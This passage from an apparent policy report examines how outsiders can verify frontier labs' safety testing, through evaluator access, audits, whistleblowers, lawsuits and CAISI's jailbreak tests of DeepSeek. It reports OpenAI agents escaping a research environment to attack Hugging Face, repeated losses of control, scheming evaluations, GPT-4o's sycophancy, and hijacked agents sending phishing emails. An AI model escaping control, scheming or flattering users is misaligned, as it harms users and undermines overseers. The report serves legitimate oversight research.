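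A government test also can't replace the company's own. Officials may focus on cyberattacks because those worry them most, and a month is short for an uplift trial. If a company answers questions about a missing card by pointing to government access, it is fair to ask what its own staff tested before the government received the model.

### Has anyone been punished for a missing report?

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, nor is any lawsuit or official inquiry over the six days that Grok 4.5 went without a card, though the Attorney General may have looked into it privately. This looks like an easy first case because the launch date can be compared with the date on the card without access to SpaceXAI's files, although the state would also have to show that the model passed the computing threshold. Publishing the card late doesn't undo the breach, if there was one, but it might reduce the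 penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

The other known complaints under SB 53 concern OpenAI, which did publish. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as a possible first test of the statute. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when that risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Fortune noted that OpenAI has also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

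OpenAI may well be right about what its framework meant. As with xAI's broken honesty limit, critics could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card.

In September the Midas Project, which had also criticised the Grok 4.5 release, complained about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. Astra had a long system card, so the complaint is about a missing part of the report, not a missing report. We can infer more from the omission because OpenAI had promised to publish the assessments. It may not matter legally whether OpenAI did the assessment, since a company that promised to publish one and didn't has broken its framework.

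State authorities have acted more readily when harm was visible. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter over sexual images that people had made with Grok without the subjects' consent (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over the same kind of images (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Neither the letter nor the lawsuits were about missing safety tests, although better testing might have caught the problem.

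The largest case so far arose from testing. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and spent about two and a half days attacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for experiments, as testers often do to measure dangerous capabilities, and ran them in an environment it had reason to know was insecure. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents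 more than 80 times during testing.

SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report few of those incidents, or none. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, or meets one of the law's other narrow definitions, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state's first public summary of reported incidents, due by 1 January 2027, will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to tell which labs had incidents.

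Private groups are also going to court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's SB 53, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the law, unlike those of New York and Illinois, doesn't expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other statutes, so a private group might one day use it to bring a case over a missing transparency report.

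In a court case, the state can subpoena records that no publication rule would cover, but the OpenAI case suggests that this may be slow. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes the state's charge as "stonewalling". OpenAI may dispute these allegations in court, but they suggest that even a state attorney general can struggle to get internal records from an unwilling lab.

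## What can outsiders verify when a lab cooperates?

A lab that doesn't want to publish its test results can still show outsiders that it ran the tests. It can let them test the model themselves, review internal evidence, or fully audit the lab's records. The more access outsiders get, the more they can establish about whether, when and how well the lab tested. So far, though, labs have decided how much access to give and have kept some control over what outsiders publish.

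### Tests by external evaluators

The best-known external evaluators include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer.

If Apollo reports that it tested a model before release, that is strong evidence that the model was tested. It doesn't show that the developer ran any tests of its own, and a test for scheming provides no evidence about biological weapons risk.

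In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the terms of such work. Z.ai had commissioned none, and the other four companies that responded gave these answers.

| Company | Some of its external evaluators | Deepest access it gave | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, SecureBio | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators need approval to publish pre-release findings; OpenAI has the final say on its system card |
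| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | No answer | Evaluators may publish after a company review, or Anthropic summarises their findings |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | The model with its safety filters off | Google publishes its own summary and has the final say |
| Meta | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI | A version without safety training or filters | No answer |

This access is enough for good elicitation on many tests, since refusals won't hide what the model can do. But none of the companies reported letting an evaluator fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings. Fine-tuning would show how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further for a harmful task. OpenAI said it had not run that kind of test on GPT-5.5 either, because it considered a version without refusals appropriate for judging misuse.

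Evaluators also had little time. Only two companies reported the longest period of continuous access that any evaluator had, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, more than three. Two weeks is plenty of time for a set of virology questions but far too short for an uplift trial. OpenAI, Google and Meta also capped the number of queries, though they allowed evaluators more than ordinary customers.

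Financial ties between labs and outside evaluators vary. Google pays evaluators for their time and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI listed CAISI, the UK institute and METR as having no financial ties to it, but left Apollo, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular off that list without describing their ties. OpenAI also gives evaluators free use of its models for testing. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access to the next model, so it has a reason to be tactful.

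OpenAI told the institute that external tests of GPT-5.5 finished after "broad internal deployment", when many of its teams were already using the model. The results could still affect the public release, but they came too late to show the model was safe before those teams started using it. Some of the tests may have started earlier, because OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Another company said its external tests had finished before broad internal use.

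The order matters because a model can do damage before its release. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Why an evaluator's silence is ambiguous

An evaluator that publishes nothing about a model may never have tested it, or may have tested it under an agreement that keeps the findings private. OpenAI said in the survey that some findings stay internal because the evaluators prefer it, and gave government testing as an example. The lack of a public report from CAISI therefore doesn't show that CAISI did no tests.

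METR published no evaluation of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, METR had early access to the model but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it had limited capacity and was already working with the company on a longer assessment. Without that explanation, an observer might have suspected that OpenAI had refused access or suppressed a bad result.

A company can remove the ambiguity without revealing any results by naming everyone who tested the model and everyone who declined. xAI did the reverse when it deleted the UK institute's name from Grok 4's card.

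### Reviews of a lab's internal evidence

Outsiders who test a model learn how it behaved, and those who read the company's own evidence can also learn what the company did, including whether it tested the model properly.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model and the tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But the answers were OpenAI's own statements, so their reliability depended on the people who wrote them.

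Later that year Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains. A reviewer can compare the two drafts to judge whether the redactions mislead the public. METR acknowledged, however, that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

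Reviewers can also find mistakes in a company's reasoning. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, for instance, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

Another METR review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

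### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The deepest of these reviews so far examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free for the work.

Anthropic gave METR data that companies almost never share. METR's report, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

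METR's main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. It compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025. METR's central estimate was that the index was now rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on this measurement, the interviews and the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

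Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and better than embarrassment, but Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

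METR had negotiated an important protection, the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It therefore published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they still have to trust its judgement.

Anthropic could also end a line of inquiry. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR disclosed this too. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

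### How METR's findings differed from Anthropic's report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

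The headline figures conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's figure of two compares the overall pace in October with that of an earlier period. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. METR also wrote more than two months later and had data on newer models. The more serious difference was that the public version left out Anthropic's view that it might already have passed the mark, and so conveyed less doubt.

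That doubt affected a safety decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

In a post that Brinsa quotes, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

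METR studied the pace of research, so its assessment doesn't establish whether Anthropic tested any particular model for biological or cyber dangers. But METR saw the kind of evidence that could answer that question, such as the date each internal model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With that date and a dated test log, a reviewer could tell whether the company had tested a model before its staff began using it widely.

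### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some companies now let outsiders work in their offices as well as read their documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

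OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Few other arrangements directly assess whether a lab's tests are any good. Transluce can read the tests and look for behaviour they would miss, such as deception, which nobody could do reliably from a system card.

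For Apollo Research's pilot, six people worked at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control during training and internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's paper, calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

That agreement proved useful within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about what the two sides agreed. But if Apollo had been bound to secrecy, it might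 have published a reassuring result in the spring, and readers would have assumed it covered far more than it did.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilots also fall short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to equal an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily.

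### What a full audit could establish

An auditor looks for records that would confirm or refute a company's claims. In January 2026, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's honesty. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a lab's claim that it ran a biology test before release.

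| Level | Kind of audit | What the auditor could conclude about the test |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, based largely on what the company provides | The evidence fits the claim, provided the company was honest |
| AAL-2 | Deeper access to records and staff, with more independent checking | The lab probably ran the test when it said it did, and an honest mistake is unlikely |
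| AAL-3 | Extensive access over a long period, with much less reliance on the company's good faith | The lab ran the test, and is unlikely to have hidden a worse result |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception | The lab could not have faked or hidden the test without a high risk of detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty, and nobody yet has the methods to do it. In some respects, METR had much more access at Anthropic than a basic AAL-1 audit involves, but its work covered one subject and the company could refuse individual requests. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and their level will depend on how much the auditors see.

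Some researchers doubt that the field is ready for audits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. As a remedy, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify.

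Cotra's objection is strong against a claim such as "this model is safe", but much weaker against "we ran the Virology Capabilities Test on the released checkpoint before launch". An auditor can check the second claim against ordinary records, without any advance in the science of AI risk. Auditors could therefore resolve most disputes about missing testing now, even while experts still disagree about which tests are good enough.

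### The records that would settle it

Four kinds of record would do most of the work. None is conclusive alone.

| Record | What it can show | How a lab could forge it | How it could be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated test logs | The questions, the model's answers, the scores and when the test ran | Run the test after launch and backdate the files | Staff kept the most flattering of several runs and deleted the rest |
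| Checkpoint identifiers | Whether the lab tested the version it released | Label another version's results with the released model's identifier | They omit filters, instructions and tools that change how the model behaves |
| Computing records | That the lab's machines ran a job of the right size at the stated time | Edit the entries, or run a meaningless job of the same size | They omit tests on an outside provider's machines |
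| Minutes of the release decision | That the people who approved the launch had seen the results | Write or rewrite them once a dispute begins | The real decision took place in a chat or a conversation |

The best checkpoint identifier is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If the weights change even slightly, so does the code. An auditor who calculates it for both the tested and the released model can tell whether they are identical without trusting the lab's labels. If the released model is open-weight, anyone can calculate its fingerprint.

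Different fingerprints don't prove that the lab tested the wrong model. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety evaluations, and that the model card summary didn't mention them. Those changes would alter the fingerprint even if they had no effect on safety. The auditor would need records of the training done between the two versions to judge whether the changes were "very minor".

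Computing records can show whether a lab ran a particular safety test only if they list individual jobs. Suppose a biology test takes 500 runs of 2 million tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At about two operations per parameter per token, the test needs 2 × 10^20 operations. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 would use 500,000 times as many. A monthly total would therefore not show whether the lab had run the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs share summaries of how they divide their computing power, privately if necessary. These could show heavy internal use of an unreleased model, but not whether anyone had tested it for biological risks.

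Records are much harder to forge when they have to agree with each other. Suppose Larch, the secretive lab invented earlier, says it ran its biology test on 3 June and released the model on 20 June. An auditor finds logs from 3 June, a job of matching size in the computing records, the same fingerprint on the tested and released models, and minutes from 17 June that include the score. To fake all this after launch, Larch would have to alter systems run by several teams and rely on everyone involved to keep quiet. If the logs exist but the computing records show that the job ran on 28 June, the auditor has good evidence that Larch ran the test after release. If none of the four records shows a biology test, and Larch normally keeps them all, the auditor can reasonably conclude that it ran none.

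Copies held outside the company are better still, because the company can't change them. Google says it doesn't log external evaluators' exchanges with its models before release, so the evaluators' own files may be the only complete record of their tests.

A lab can protect its own records in the same way. On the day a test ends, it can calculate a fingerprint of the log file, a code that reveals nothing about the file's contents, and publish it. If someone later questions whether the test took place, the lab can show the file to an auditor, who recalculates the code and confirms that the file existed on that date. The lab could still record false answers. It could also publish codes for several versions of the log and later produce only the best one, so an auditor should ask to see the file behind every code.

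## What can be learned without a lab's cooperation?

A lab that shows auditors none of these records still can't control everything outsiders learn. Its employees may talk to reporters or regulators, a court may make its executives testify, and anyone can test a model once it is public. So far, outsiders have learned more from these sources about how well labs tested than about whether they tested at all.

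### Insiders and the press

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

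A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The representative said the team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities. The team had also reportedly agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

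Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI ran the tests and that they took a week, which is long enough to run sets of questions but not an uplift trial. The preparedness team also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. That may be the most worrying detail in the article, because even a good test is of little use if nobody has time to think about the result.

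OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August, described the tests the company had run and what it found, but readers had to learn from a newspaper that the testing had been rushed.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and described the testing as less thorough than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automation had made its evaluations faster. When another journalist asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed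 to the company's newly updated safety framework, which did little to answer the question.

OpenAI's explanation may be partly right. GPT-4 probably needed six months because people were still working out how to test such a model, and automated question sets run quickly. But automation can't give experts more time to probe a model or shorten a trial with human participants. Five days after the report, OpenAI released o3 and its system card together, but publishing a card on time doesn't rule out rushed testing.

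Reports like these are easy to overcount. Several outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeated the *Financial Times* story within hours, but all relied on the same eight people. Insiders also see only part of a company, so an employee who has never heard of a biology test may work in another department. One former OpenAI employee told a journalist that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible.

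Some insiders exaggerate, too. Hayden Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (The Verge, February 2026) quotes a former employee who called safety "a dead org at xAI". According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, the same person said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that another former employee complained about a lack of safety standards. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", the headline of a 2026 MEXC article, and attributed some of the departures to a restructuring.

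The claim of "zero safety whatsoever" can't be literally true of testing. The departing head of xAI's safety team listed the company's first model cards among the team's achievements, and xAI published another card, for Grok 4.20, that April. The former employee may have meant that xAI put few limits on what Grok would say or draw, which is a complaint about safeguards rather than testing. Musk's reply that safety is everyone's job isn't reassuring either, because it may mean that nobody is specifically responsible for running the virology test.

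### Whistleblowers

An employee who reports wrongdoing openly takes a bigger risk than an anonymous source but has some legal protection. California's labour code bars employers from punishing workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, whether they tell a government agency or someone with authority inside the company.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has added more specific protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that their company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation. In Europe, people can report violations of the AI Act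 anonymously through the AI Office's online tool.

These laws have gaps. An engineer outside the safety team might not qualify for SB 53's protection. More importantly, the general labour code protects people who report violations of the law, and skipping a voluntary test may not break the law. Under SB 53, skipping the test is a violation if a large developer promised it in its framework.

The best-documented case is Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025 who sued the company in June 2026. SB 53 wasn't in force while Kim worked there, so the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight had to argue in the complaint that Kim's warnings about Grok concerned possible violations of laws on weapons information, discrimination and unfair competition.

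Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, called AI safety "useless", resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4, and fired Kim just before a planned presentation on safety to the company's leaders. Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of another model to avoid tests that EU law required, and that Musk had to intervene. That model, named in the complaint as Grok Code 1, is apparently the one xAI released as Grok Code Fast 1.

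If this is true, a senior executive tried to avoid legally required tests, but Musk's intervention may have ensured that xAI ran them. xAI also published a card for Grok Code Fast 1, which included the honesty score that exceeded xAI's own limit. Kim says the safety team was gathering data on risks such as biological weapons from July 2025, which is some evidence that xAI was looking for dangers.

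No court has ruled on any of this. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim is seeking damages and now works as president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The job gives Kim a professional interest in the subject, but it is also one a sincere critic would be likely to take.

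The allegation about Grok Code 1 took about ten months to become public. Someone who looked for a whistleblower in late 2025 would have found none and might have been wrongly reassured. Employees have many reasons to stay quiet. Few of them know whether a particular test took place, and those who do may have signed confidentiality agreements. In a 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to relax such agreements. Speaking out can also cost employees a lot of money. Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to keep his shares from vesting.

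The lack of a whistleblower is only weak evidence that a lab ran its safety tests. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that it did. If the lab didn't run them, there is a 10% chance that an employee will publicly expose this within a year. If it did, there is a 1% chance that someone will falsely accuse it of skipping them. By Bayes' rule, a year without an accusation raises the outsider's estimate only from 80% to about 81%, while an accusation lowers it to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but an accusation remains much stronger evidence than silence as long as exposure is unlikely and false accusations are much rarer.

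Protecting employees from retaliation could encourage more of them to report problems, so a lack of reports would be stronger evidence that nothing is wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Pennsylvania Attorney General and other states asked the company to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. They also asked it to preserve its records of the incident, because an investigator would need those records to check an employee's story.

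### Lawsuits and testimony

Many of the public claims about rushed testing now come from lawsuits. A complaint is one side's account, which no judge or jury has yet tested. The California Attorney General begins the state's complaint against OpenAI by stating that its allegations are based on "information and belief", a standard phrase for things plaintiffs believe but may not know first-hand.

Several suits concern GPT-4o's week of tests. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved up the launch to compete with Google. This "made proper safety testing impossible", according to their complaint (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). Florida made a similar allegation in June 2026, accusing the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier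 Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). A private suit followed the same pattern that month (Tech Justice Law Project, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026).

These suits add less evidence than they seem to. The Lines complaint repeats the remark about the launch party that the *Washington Post* had published two years earlier. Florida's complaint, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, includes the words "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it", which come from the same *Post* article. Lines's lawyers also went beyond the *Post*'s reporting when they wrote that Altman "compressed months of safety testing into a single week". The *Post* had not reported that OpenAI ever planned months of tests for GPT-4o.

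Lines and Florida make one claim that wasn't in the article, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. This conflicts with the account of the preparedness team's representative, who told the *Post* that the team had the full support of top executives. Emails or testimony could show who is right, and that would add to the public record.

The rushed tests may also have little to do with the harm in some of these cases. OpenAI designed the one-week protocol to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Running the same tests for much longer might not have shown how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager.

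Testimony is usually better evidence than a complaint, because witnesses speak under oath and the other side can question them. In the spring of 2026, a federal jury heard Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board. According to Tokenfeed, she said this was untrue and made sure the model went to the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her broader criticism that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

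Murati was very well placed to know what happened, though she had fallen out with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Her testimony suggests that he tried to avoid a safety review and failed. A board review is different from a test, because a company could test a model thoroughly and release it without the board's approval, or hold a formal review of very poor tests.

Other evidence from the trial is easy to misread. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and put this to an expert witness, Schizer, who said that no board could accept such conduct. But Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer's answer assumed the lawyer would prove the facts. A headline about the answer could easily have led readers to think an expert had found that OpenAI skipped a review. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model Murati described, her testimony also contradicts part of the lawyer's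 claim.

The trial also revisited the use of GPT-4 in India, reportedly before a safety board had approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Directors have far better access than outsiders, so their alarm deserves some weight, but they also had other complaints about Altman.

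The jury rejected Musk's claim in May 2026. Its verdict was about OpenAI's mission, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the testimony about safety reviews. A trial can produce useful sworn evidence without settling questions about safety testing.

### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it makes a materially false statement. AI labs have recently begun to face this duty. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned its first public share sale for 12 June 2026, three days after Kim sued. Condon, of the Associated Press, reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when several states subpoenaed it over the safety of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect users.

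The most useful statements in a prospectus are specific ones about the past, such as "we tested every model for biological risks before release". Such a statement would be better evidence than a remark on social media, because it could cost the lab a lot of money if it were false. General warnings are much less useful, because a sentence like "our testing may not detect every dangerous capability" would be true of both a very careful lab and one that barely tests.

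A prospectus that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the company did none. Securities law is meant to protect people's money, so companies mainly disclose facts that would matter to an investor, and one skipped biology test might not be one of them.

### Tests of the released model

Outsiders don't need a lab's permission to test a public model. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with academic institutions and other agencies.

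The safeguards on DeepSeek's models were much weaker, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek's most secure model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Likelihood, as an agent, of following malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task | 12 times as high | Baseline |

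CAISI ran the second test in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's model was therefore less capable in an area that can be dangerous, even though its safeguards were easier to get around.

CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese companies. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But its jailbreak findings fit what Cisco had found in R1 months earlier, and the gap is too big for small differences in method to explain.

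None of this shows whether DeepSeek had tested the models itself. A lab that never looked for jailbreaks would probably release a model with weak safeguards, but so might a lab that found the problem and decided that fixing it would take too long or make the model refuse too many harmless requests. DeepSeek had already tested R1 for jailbreaks when CAISI published its results, and kept the model available anyway. The safety assessment in *Nature* had appeared earlier that month.

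In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users excessively, which users noticed within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it released the update because its other tests and early users' reactions looked good. Someone who saw only the flattery could easily have concluded that nobody had tried the update before release.

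A bad result from an outside test should still somewhat lower confidence that the lab tested for jailbreaks. Suppose 40% of labs that test for jailbreaks release a model with weak safeguards anyway, compared with 80% of labs that don't test. An observer who was 80% confident that the lab had tested should be about 67% confident after seeing CAISI's result.

Good results are also ambiguous, because outsiders usually can't remove a closed model's refusals. They can investigate an open-weight model much more fully by removing its safeguards or training it further, so the public could in principle learn more about the dangers of DeepSeek's models than about those of models from a closed lab that publishes equally little.

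Outside tests are most useful for checking a specific claim, such as xAI's report that Grok 4 refused almost all the harmful requests in its test set. When a lab publishes no safety results, outside testers have no such claim to check.

Tests after release also come late. CAISI published its evaluation more than eight months after R1 came out, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% in that time. Outsiders can warn people who already use a model, but their tests can't replace one that might have stopped its release.

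### Indirect signs

Observers also draw conclusions from a lab's staffing and the timing of its releases, though these signs vary a lot in strength. Staff departures are more informative about the quality of testing, while release delays and accidents are better evidence that testing took place.

| Sign | Evidence on whether the lab tested | Evidence on how good the tests were |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers leave | Very weak | Weak, or moderate if the people who ran the tests leave |
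| The lab hires someone to lead testing | Weak, and only for later models | Weak |
| Little time between training and release | Weak for quick tests, strong for long ones | Moderate |
| The lab delays a release over a specific danger | Strong for that danger | Moderate |
| An accident happens during testing | Very strong for that kind of test | Moderate evidence of poor containment |

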